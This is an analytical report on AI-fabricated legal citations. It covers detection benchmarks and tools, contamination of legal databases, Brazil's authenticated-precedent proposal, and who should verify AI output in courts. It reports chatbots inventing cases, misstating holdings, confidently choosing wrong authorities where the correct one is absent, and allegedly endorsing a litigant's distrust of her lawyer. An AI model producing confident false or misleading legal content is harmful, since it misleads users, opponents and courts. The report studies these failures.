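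The main argument for new rules is that existing duties have gaps. Rule 11 does not cover appeals or discovery motions. Some professional rules prohibit only knowingly false statements. A court may also hesitate to punish lawyers it has not warned, as the Third Circuit majority did. Florida's rule addresses all three problems within the state's courts because it covers any filing, does not require knowledge and gives advance notice. California's citation rule is less complete because it keeps the state's existing exception for discovery motions.

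These gaps matter more in some countries than in others. American federal judges can usually punish careless citations already, so a new certification requirement mainly adds clarity. In France it is unclear whether carelessness counts as abuse, and in Brazil courts normally fine the client rather than the lawyer. A statute that required lawyers to verify their authorities and let judges fine those who did not would resolve both problems.

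A new rule will do less for self-represented litigants, who account for most of the recorded American cases. Some may learn of Florida's rule only when a judge questions a citation. A warning on the filing form, next to a link to a free case law database, would reach them earlier.

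## Can software catch fabricated citations before a court relies on them?

Software can find most invented cases if it has a fairly complete database to search. It is worse at catching wrong page numbers and misdescribed decisions, and it flags genuine citations that somebody then has to look up by hand.

### Three checks

The easiest check is whether the source exists, and it takes no legal judgment. A program looks up the citation's number in a database and compares the case name there with the one in the brief. The comparison matters because "925 F.3d 1339", the number given for "Varghese", belongs to a real decision with another name. The Free Law Project's website, CourtListener, has a free page for looking up one citation at a time. According to Hicks, developers can use a related service to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations.

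To check a quotation, the program also needs the text of the decision. It can search for the quoted words, but lawyers may properly shorten a quotation or put a changed word in brackets, so the search has to allow for these edits while still catching improper changes. According to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), a lookup can expose missing cases and mismatched names, but checking quotations, page numbers and holdings requires access to the opinion.

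Checking whether a decision supports the claim requires legal judgment. A reader has to separate what the court decided from the arguments it merely described, and then work out how broadly the ruling applies. When Liu and colleagues prepared their test of citation checkers, a second, senior expert reviewed 40 of the misstated holdings. The experts agreed on 95% of them, and the rest were borderline cases, which have no agreed answer for software to match.

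A citation can pass all three checks and still mislead if a later court has overruled the decision. Paid services called citators track this, and the Free Law Project is building a free one.

### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers have tried to prevent errors with retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of legal documents and gives the language model the question along with the passages it found. The model can copy a case's name and number from those passages instead of reconstructing them from its training, which should make it much less likely to invent a case. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis.

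In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three such products and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model without a legal database. They registered the questions in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. The three products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two products. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

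Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that gave incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement, so these figures, which run as high as a third, do not measure how often the tools invented cases. Westlaw's tool, for example, made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In a preliminary trial, Lexis+ AI applied the test from *Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so software that only checks whether a case exists would not have caught the error.

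Retrieval does less to prevent misdescribed cases because the model still has to write the description. The search usually selects passages with similar wording, but a decision's relevance also depends on its court, its date and any special conditions. The model must also combine several passages, and it may follow a common rule from its training instead of a narrower one in the retrieved text. The errors in *Farris*, where the lawyer had used a Westlaw AI tool, were of this kind. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with another author who had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

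The products have changed since 2024, so the range of 17% to 33% is now mainly of historical interest. In a newer experiment on how often chatbots invent cases, Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 drafting tasks based on real court filings and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if it matched no case or matched a case with a different name. The share of false citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

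That experiment did not measure misdescribed cases. Hicks reports on separate research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had set aside.

### Finding planted errors

The June 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests the opposite skill, finding false citations in someone else's text. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of holdings from the earlier study *Large Legal Fictions*, checked them against Westlaw, and found only 42 correct. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

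They tested five models on 390 of the 1,300 items in two ways. In one, the model was given only the excerpt. In the other, it worked as an agent that could take up to 30 steps to search CourtListener and the web and read opinions. As an agent, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% without the tools, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were actually false. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the model Opus 4.8, caught fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right.

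The share of errors caught depended heavily on the type of fault. The table gives results for three of the models working as agents.

| Fault | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
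| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases slightly overstate the models' ability, because the researchers invented the names of law reports as well as the numbers. A chatbot usually names a real series, as it did with "Varghese". However, two of the models also caught every mismatched name, a check that "Varghese" would have failed.

Page numbers were hard for a different reason. Often only Westlaw and Lexis have the page breaks of the printed reports, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which a better model cannot make up for.

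GPT-5 also ran out of steps, which accounted for more than a third of its misses. It needed 15.3 steps on average for an excerpt that typically contained two citations. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it in full would take far more work.

The agent also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". Those flags were correct, but a court would not want to treat a mistyped digit as a fabrication.

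Two other tools attempt all or most of these checks. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program that extracts each case citation, checks that it is real and assesses whether it supports the text. In a test on 26 court filings known to contain false citations, the program took about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no error rates.

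Clearbrief, a commercial product, compares each sentence with its cited source and flags sentences with a low similarity score, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). If the text of a case is available only on Westlaw, the user can upload a copy. A similarity score could miss a sentence that differs from its source only by the word "not". The tool also lets reviewers record why they ignored a warning, which could help a supervising lawyer see whether anyone had looked at the flagged cases.

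### False alarms in 10,000 genuine citations

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, a court that screens 10,000 genuine citations would wrongly flag 100 of them.

The real rate depends largely on gaps in the database. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from their older briefs and could not find 2,854 of them (10.2%) on CourtListener. Most of the missing citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The researchers then examined how models treated 132 genuine citations that were missing in this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Applied to the court's 10,000 citations, those rates give the following estimates.

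| Method | Calculation | Genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything missing from the database | 10,000 × 10.2% | about 1,020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10,000 × 10.2% × 65.9% | about 670 |
| GPT-5 | 10,000 × 10.2% × 25% | about 255 |

These estimates cover only the first check. Mistaken warnings about quotations and holdings would add to them.

Suppose the court also receives 100 invented cases and GPT-5 catches all of them. It would raise 355 flags, 72% of them for genuine cases. If a clerk needed five minutes to clear each of the 255 false alarms, the work would take about 21 hours. That may still be worthwhile, since the alternative is to look up all 10,100 citations or to trust them. But a flag is far too weak to justify a sanction and can only be a reason to ask the lawyer for a copy of the decision.

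A more complete database would help catch fabricated citations more than a better model would. In Canada, where the free database CanLII covers nearly all judgments since 2001, a tribunal could reasonably say that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

### When none of the options is right

In the benchmark, weaker models were too quick to call a missing case false. Demir's October 2026 study, *Commit or Abstain?*, found that many models make the opposite error when the right authority is absent, picking a wrong one instead of reporting that it is missing.

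Demir used 5,314 multiple-choice questions from CaseHOLD, a larger dataset made from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case but omits the description of that case's holding, and the model has to choose the right description from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and made it the right answer in 1,670 questions by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

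Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in these questions, at rates from 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini). Demir also tested four "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026 and returns a probability for each option without writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30.1% of cases, but it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct holding. Every ordinary model wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time.

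It can make sense to accept more unnecessary "none" answers in exchange for fewer wrong holdings, because a wrong holding can end up in a brief, while an unnecessary "none" leaves the lawyer to do a search. Demir tried this by accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same one. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost.

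The study is better evidence about overconfidence than about how well citation checkers work. The models saw the passage that cited the case but not the cited decision, which a proper checker would open. They were also mostly inexpensive models running at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Swapping one real holding for another, as the study did, tests only one way that authority can be missing. The case may also be invented, overruled or from the wrong jurisdiction.

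### False cases inside legal databases

All of these checks rely on a database free of invented cases. But when a publisher adds a judgment that quotes an invented case, even to condemn it, the false name enters the database too. A search for that name then returns a result from a real court. This contamination can make an invented case look genuine to a person or a program.

"Varghese" was the first well-known example. Westlaw and Lexis briefly included its text, then removed it and put Castel's copy back as an image, which readers can see but a text search cannot find. According to the UNC Law Library, both publishers now place a notice on judgments that discuss fabricated citations and try not to link the false ones. They have sometimes linked an invented case to the real one that shares its number. By 5 June 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried a notice.

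The precautions seem to have worked for "Varghese". By June 2026 only one other court had cited it, and that court, in *Fletcher*, cited it as an example of the danger.

The notices are less useful to software. When Lexis introduced new wording in June, its search engine could not yet find that wording, so a program could not easily have used the notice to exclude the judgments that carried it. A notice also depends on somebody recognising the false citation. If a judge unknowingly adopts an invented case from a lawyer's draft, the judgment contains no warning that the case is false.

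In the benchmark, when GPT-5 could not find a case on CourtListener, it sometimes confirmed the citation by finding another opinion that cited the same case. This did no harm in the test because all the missing citations were genuine. But the same method could confirm "Marriage of Twigg", the invented case in the California dispute over the dog, because it was cited in a court order. A checker should accept a citation only when it finds the decision itself, preferably in the records of the court that issued it.

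### Authenticated precedents in Brazil

Castro Júnior and Villas Boas (2026), in *Jurisprudência autenticada e governança da informação jurídica*, propose that courts certify precedents before an AI system uses them. Castro Júnior, a computing researcher, and Villas Boas, an appeal judge in the state of Goiás, argue that a precedent loses its connection to the official source as soon as someone copies it into a petition or private database, and that better models alone will not restore that connection.

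Their system stands between the court's collection of precedents and the language model:

1. The user searches the official collection through a chat window.
2. The system gives each *ementa* (the official summary of a decision) that it finds a unique cryptographic code, created at that moment.
3. It combines the summaries and codes with the facts of the case and the drafting instructions.
4. It sends all of this to the language model.
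5. The model writes the draft and copies each code next to the summary it belongs to.
6. After publication, anyone can enter the code on a public website and compare the quoted text with the official version.

The last step is the most valuable. In the Acre case, the losing side's lawyer had to find out alone that the STJ decisions did not exist. With a code beside each precedent, the lawyer could have checked them in minutes, and a missing code would have been a reason to suspect the citation.

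Castro Júnior and Villas Boas say that the method eliminates the risk of hallucination, but they report no measured test, and the claim is too strong. A language model still copies the summary and the code in step five, and it can alter a word or attach a code to the wrong text. Someone would have to use the website to discover the error. The code also doesn't show whether the precedent fits the case. As Castro Júnior and Villas Boas acknowledge, a summary leaves out much of the reasoning, so a judge could cite an authentic *ementa* for a point that the full decision does not support.

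The system also covers documents that a court writes with its own tool. It would not stop a lawyer from pasting citations fabricated by ChatGPT into a petition, although the proposal includes a warning for summaries without a code. That warning would be useful only once most genuine citations had codes.

### Checking documents when they are filed

A court could check citations automatically as documents arrive if each decision had an official identifier and appeared in an open database. The check digits in Brazil's case numbers would let a filing system reject most randomly invented numbers without searching the database, but it would have to look up a European ECLI code. For the second and third checks, the database must also provide the full text with stable page or paragraph numbers, and it should mark decisions that a higher court has overturned.

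Courts that do not publish all their judgments could still support the first check by running a register that confirms whether they issued a decision with a given number and date, without revealing the text or the parties' names. This would reduce false alarms about unpublished rulings, but quotations from them would remain unverifiable.

Another approach is to make the filer supply the material. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* suggests that litigants attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the American courts' filing system compare the copies with the brief's table of authorities. This avoids gaps in public databases, because the filer must already have the decision. But a program that only matched names would have accepted the ChatGPT texts that the lawyers in *Mata* filed as copies of their cases. A second National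 Law Review article proposes links to authoritative sources instead, which are harder to fake because the filer does not control the source.

Companies already sell screening software to courts. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* advertises a product that compares cited cases and statutes with real sources, sends every warning to a person for review, and never rejects a filing automatically. Given the likely number of false alarms, that is the right design, because an automatic rejection could make someone miss a deadline when a genuine case is missing from the database.

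Some courts appear to be trying such tools. LawSnap's *AI Court Adoption* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, has begun a pilot with the company Learned Hand, whose software is supposed to flag lawyers' misrepresentations and draft orders. LawSnap adds that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states adopted the software earlier. LawSnap's account is secondhand, however, and a tool that flags misrepresentations may not look up every citation. Using the same software for both tasks is also risky, because a model that misreads a case while checking a brief may repeat the mistake in the order.

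Courts could run the same checks on their own rulings. If the publishing system ran them before releasing any ruling, they would be harder to bypass than the office reviews, which the drafts of Judges Neals and Wingate did not go through.

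## Who should have to verify what a deployed AI system says?

Courts in both traditions mostly expect the person who signs a document to verify it, whatever software was used to write it. Supervisors, judges, the institutions that provide AI tools and the companies that develop them could share this duty. Each can check different things, and the effort required varies widely.

### The person who signs

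A signature identifies for the court a person who chose to rely on the text. The signer can check a citation before anyone else spends time on it, and can usually find out how it got into the document. The court has authority over whoever files papers in its case, but usually none over the company that built the chatbot. The administrative court in Milan and the Ninth Circuit both held signers responsible on this basis without having to examine the software.

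A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in minutes. Reading it takes longer, but lawyers had to read their authorities before chatbots existed. Reviewing the finished text won't reveal some errors, however. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a binding decision. Nothing in a draft points to a missing decision, so the lawyer can find it only by doing the research again.

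New York's general rule on signatures already binds everyone who signs a court paper, including people without a lawyer. Since 1 June 2026, the state's judges have also been able to adopt a model rule on AI that requires users to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and make sure that a filing contains no fabricated material. Williams objects that nobody has published the task-by-task error rates that users would need to understand those limitations. That is a serious problem for a lawyer deciding how far to trust an AI summary of a long record, but it matters less for citations, because a lawyer can look up every one without knowing how often the tool invents them.

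### Supervisors and judges

Supervisors decide how much time junior lawyers get, which tools the office uses and who reads the cases. American professional rules make supervisors responsible for the lawyers and assistants they supervise. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* explains that the ABA's 2024 opinion brings AI tools under the rule on nonlawyer assistants, so lawyers have the same duties when supervising a chatbot as when supervising a paralegal.

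A supervisor can easily ask to see a copy of each cited case, whereas rereading every case would double the work. Writing a policy takes even less effort but achieves less. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material. Williams attributes this to the policy's failure to specify how much verification the tool and task required, though even a minimal search would expose an invented case.

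It makes sense for judges to verify whatever they adopt as their own, because they have databases and staff, and a false authority does the most damage in a ruling. New York's guidance follows this approach. Under it, judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and they should validate the output independently. But if only judges had to check, parties could easily file fabrications and leave the public to pay for exposing them.

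Many judges have had little preparation for verifying what AI systems say. ComplexDiscovery describes a survey of 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their work, mainly for legal research, and 45.5% said their court administration had not provided any AI training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

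### Deployers and developers

A deployer is the person or institution that puts an AI system to use. A lawyer who opens ChatGPT is a deployer, but a court or large firm that supplies a tool to its staff can do much more. It can test the tool once for everybody, connect it to a legal database and block unsuitable products. Brazil's Resolution 615 gives courts duties of this kind. However, the institution cannot check every answer in advance.

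In New York, the court system's technology division approves the tools that judges and staff may use. Approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. According to the court policy, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. Williams calls the wider arrangement a "misallocation" because rules and guidance leave legal aid organisations and individual judges to run their own small reliability tests, whose results can't be compared. Shared tests would be cheaper and more informative, but somebody would still have to look up the citations in each brief.

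The developer can change a product for all its users at once, for example by making it show the source of every citation or withhold citations it cannot find. But the developer does not know what a particular user will file, in which court or on what facts, so it cannot judge whether a real case supports the user's argument. Existing law does not clearly require developers to verify legal citations.

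### Does punishing the signer deter others?

The number of recorded cases kept rising through 2025 while judges were fining lawyers. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, decided in March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each, reasoning that smaller fines had been inadequate. But these two lawyers are a poor guide to how most lawyers respond to penalties. Both had disciplinary records, and a trial court had suspended one of them for five years while he was working on these appeals. They also refused to comply with the Sixth Circuit's order to explain themselves.

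*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes the opposite view, that sanctions keep lawyers checking because the consequences of a mistake are worse than the effort of verification. Its evidence is sanctions and certification orders, which show that penalties exist but not that lawyers check.

The argument also depends on the chance of being fined. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. Considering only these costs, a $5,000 fine makes checking worthwhile if the chance of being fined exceeds 12%. With a $15,000 fine, the threshold falls to 4%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case lowers the threshold further. But a lawyer who believes the chatbot's citations are real will think the chance of being fined is near zero, whatever the size of the fine.

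Growing use of AI could explain much of the rise. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI grew from 14% to 26% in a year. If users were as careless as before, that growth alone would have nearly doubled their errors. The apparent fall in new cases during 2026 could reflect some deterrence, but it could also reflect the better tools that Charlotin credits.

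### What happens when people are told to check everything

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an AI-assisted labelling task were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people also skip independent checks more often under heavy mental load. A tired lawyer checking the fortieth citation in a brief faces both the extra effort and the mental load.

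Professional stakes may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily lawyers trust a chatbot.

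But training does not remove the problem. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, taught students to verify AI output and then studied the assignments of 28 volunteers. He writes in LSJ's *The sirens song of GenAI* that several had not followed the training. They rarely cited invented sources but more often attributed claims to real sources that did not contain them. Alimardani missed some of these errors until he spent several hours on each assignment. He suggests that users become less careful as they read polished answers, which he calls "verification drift". The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish what caused the errors.

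Warnings and rewards have had limited effects in experiments. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that researchers at Boston University warned students about ChatGPT's errors in summarising academic sources and in complex mathematics. The warning led students to check summaries more often but made no significant difference to how often they checked the mathematics. In an experiment at the Wharton School, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones reduced but did not eliminate people's deference to faulty AI.

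Changing the order of work looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer. Explanations also reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the whole task alone, though in other studies they increased it. A lawyer could therefore choose the main authorities before asking for a draft, and use a tool that opens each cited passage beside the text.

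### Can someone without a lawyer check at all?

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% reported any independent verification, and 9.8% of the posts described comparing answers from several chatbots. More than half of those who reported checking therefore relied at least partly on another language model, which is not an independent record. Some of the others may have checked without saying so, and Reddit posters are not typical of all litigants.

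Litigants can use free databases to check whether many cases exist, though fewer in Germany. But deciding whether a case supports an argument requires legal skill, and people often turn to a chatbot because they don't have a lawyer. Williams notes that low-income Americans receive too little or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

Courts could reasonably require self-represented litigants to open every case they cite and provide a copy or link, without judging their reading of it by a lawyer's standard. Fines are unlikely to deter many of them before they file. In Cohen-Sasson's study of American federal complaints, those with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers, who have no earlier sanction to learn from and little reason to follow legal news.

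### Marketing and disclaimers

Developers influence how much their users check. A busy lawyer could reasonably take LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations to mean that the company had already checked them. Pfefferkorn argues that companies should not let their marketing "outgun their disclaimers". Every company whose products Magesh and colleagues tested also appears in the court cases in her study that name a tool.

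A disclaimer makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance, and it may protect the developer against a claim by its own customer. It does much less for the opponent who has to search for an invented case, because the opponent never agreed to the chatbot's terms. The Boston experiment also suggests that a general warning will not make users check every kind of output.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

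A lawsuit in Chicago tests whether such an opponent can recover its costs from a developer. According to the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed in March, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against the company in January 2024 and gave up the right to bring it again. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She allegedly showed his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. The answer was yes, so she dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write her own court papers.

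Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, puts the total at more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement (tortious interference with a contract);
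- OpenAI helped her misuse the courts (abuse of process);
- OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill, and that users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper, and that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require.

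Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that under product liability law a company is responsible for the tools it makes. Nippon says OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model, and knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. Kalish points out that Nippon relied on an old Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 statute specifically bars corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

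Even if Nippon won, the ruling would do little to settle who must verify citations. Kalish mentions one fabricated citation among the filings, and Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* mentions one that was "garbled". If every citation had been genuine, Nippon would still have had to answer motions in a case it had settled. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was the product's design rather than hallucination. A more direct test of a developer's responsibility for false citations would be a claim by someone who had paid lawyers to search for cases that turned out not to exist.

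### If the error is predictable

In March 2026 Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argued that fabrication is a foreseeable result of how language models work. Their simplified model represents each type of content as a vector, a list of numbers. It keeps a weighted average, N, of everything in the conversation so far. It then writes whichever type of content is most closely aligned with N, measured by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Correct law has the vector (0.8, 0, 0) and fabrication has (0.9, 0.5, 0), so fabrication takes over when

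0.9N₁ + 0.5N₂ > 0.8N₁, or N₁ > −5N₂

The facts and the unsettled legal question in the prompt make N₂ negative, which at first prevents fabrication. Each correct passage raises N₁ and brings N₂ closer to zero. After six correct passages, the model starts inventing "Varghese".

With these numbers, a long enough run of correct law always ends in fabrication, but real chatbots do not always follow that pattern. Restrepo and colleagues chose the numbers rather than measuring them in a chatbot, so the calculation illustrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that it causes hallucinations. It also shows why spot checks can fail, since a lawyer who finds the opening pages accurate may stop checking before the invented case appears.

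Restrepo and colleagues' legal argument does not depend on the model. A client suing for malpractice must show that the lawyer fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably prudent lawyer would have done, and that this caused a loss. If fabrication is foreseeable, a prudent lawyer checks for it. Hundreds of published rulings have already made it foreseeable. Restrepo and colleagues also accept that courts can sanction lawyers under existing duties.

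Foreseeability also matters for developers, who know more about their products' errors than lawyers do. Restrepo and colleagues note that a New York court allowed product liability and negligence claims to proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, over the design of an algorithm. They think similar claims against AI vendors may become viable, but courts have not settled whether product liability covers failures in AI legal research.

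### What a workable duty needs

The court cases suggest that a duty to verify is likely to fail without an independent source, a named person, time, a record and a consequence.

Whoever checks a citation must use a source independent of the model. The lawyer in *Mata* tried to check "Varghese" by asking the chatbot that had fabricated it. Judge Wingate's rule that staff must attach a printout of each case avoids this mistake, provided the printout comes from a legal database.

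One named person must do the checking, because when several people share the job, each can assume that another has done it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, three lawyers shared responsibility for the motions and none looked up the cases. The person checking also needs the skill to understand what they find, which an unlicensed graduate or an untrained litigant may lack.

Employers and courts most easily overlook the time that verification takes. The judge in Acre blamed his workload, and Pfefferkorn describes similar pressure on lawyers in small firms. Williams cites the "verification-value paradox", in which checking AI output can use up most of the time the AI saved. If an office treats all the time saved as free and assigns more work, its staff cannot fulfil their duty to verify.

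New York's courts keep the AI prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records that are open to audit and disclosure. Prompts can show how a false citation arose, but not whether anyone opened the case. A log of who read each case would show that. In *LNU v. Blanche*, it would have shown that no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

The consequence should fall on someone who could have prevented the error. Brazilian and Italian courts often depart from this principle by making the client pay, and the judge in *Contreras* faced no reported penalty beyond having the case reassigned to a colleague. There is little evidence on which consequences work best. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) collected 9,705 media reports of AI incidents in many fields and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. This required adding four categories to an existing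 list of safety measures: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. At least one of the new categories appeared in more than three-quarters of the classified reports. The study records only what the media reported, so it cannot show whether a response was carried out or prevented another incident.

Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need. Appeal courts had a similar reason to punish lawyers who blamed invented cases on typing errors, because a false explanation keeps the court from correcting the record.

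This evidence comes mostly from cases where verification failed, so it shows what was missing in those cases but not how often a duty that met all five conditions would succeed.

### Uses of AI outside the courts

Courts are unusually well suited to a verification duty. A citation refers to a document that either exists or does not, someone signs the filing, and an opponent has a reason to challenge the filing. The judge can impose a penalty and publish the reasons.

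Some of these conditions exist elsewhere. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* says that doctors in hospitals still review AI-written summaries because mistakes can harm patients. But a private conversation with a chatbot may meet none of these conditions. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Nobody signs such advice or has a professional duty to check it, and no public register lists the right treatment for a particular patient.

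An AI agent that acts for a business may carry an error into later steps before anyone reviews it, so checking a finished document, as courts require, would come too late. The case for putting more of the duty to verify on deployers and developers is stronger where nobody signs the output, or where a signer would have no chance to check it. The court cases do not show how well that would work, since courts have so far sanctioned almost exclusively the people who file documents.
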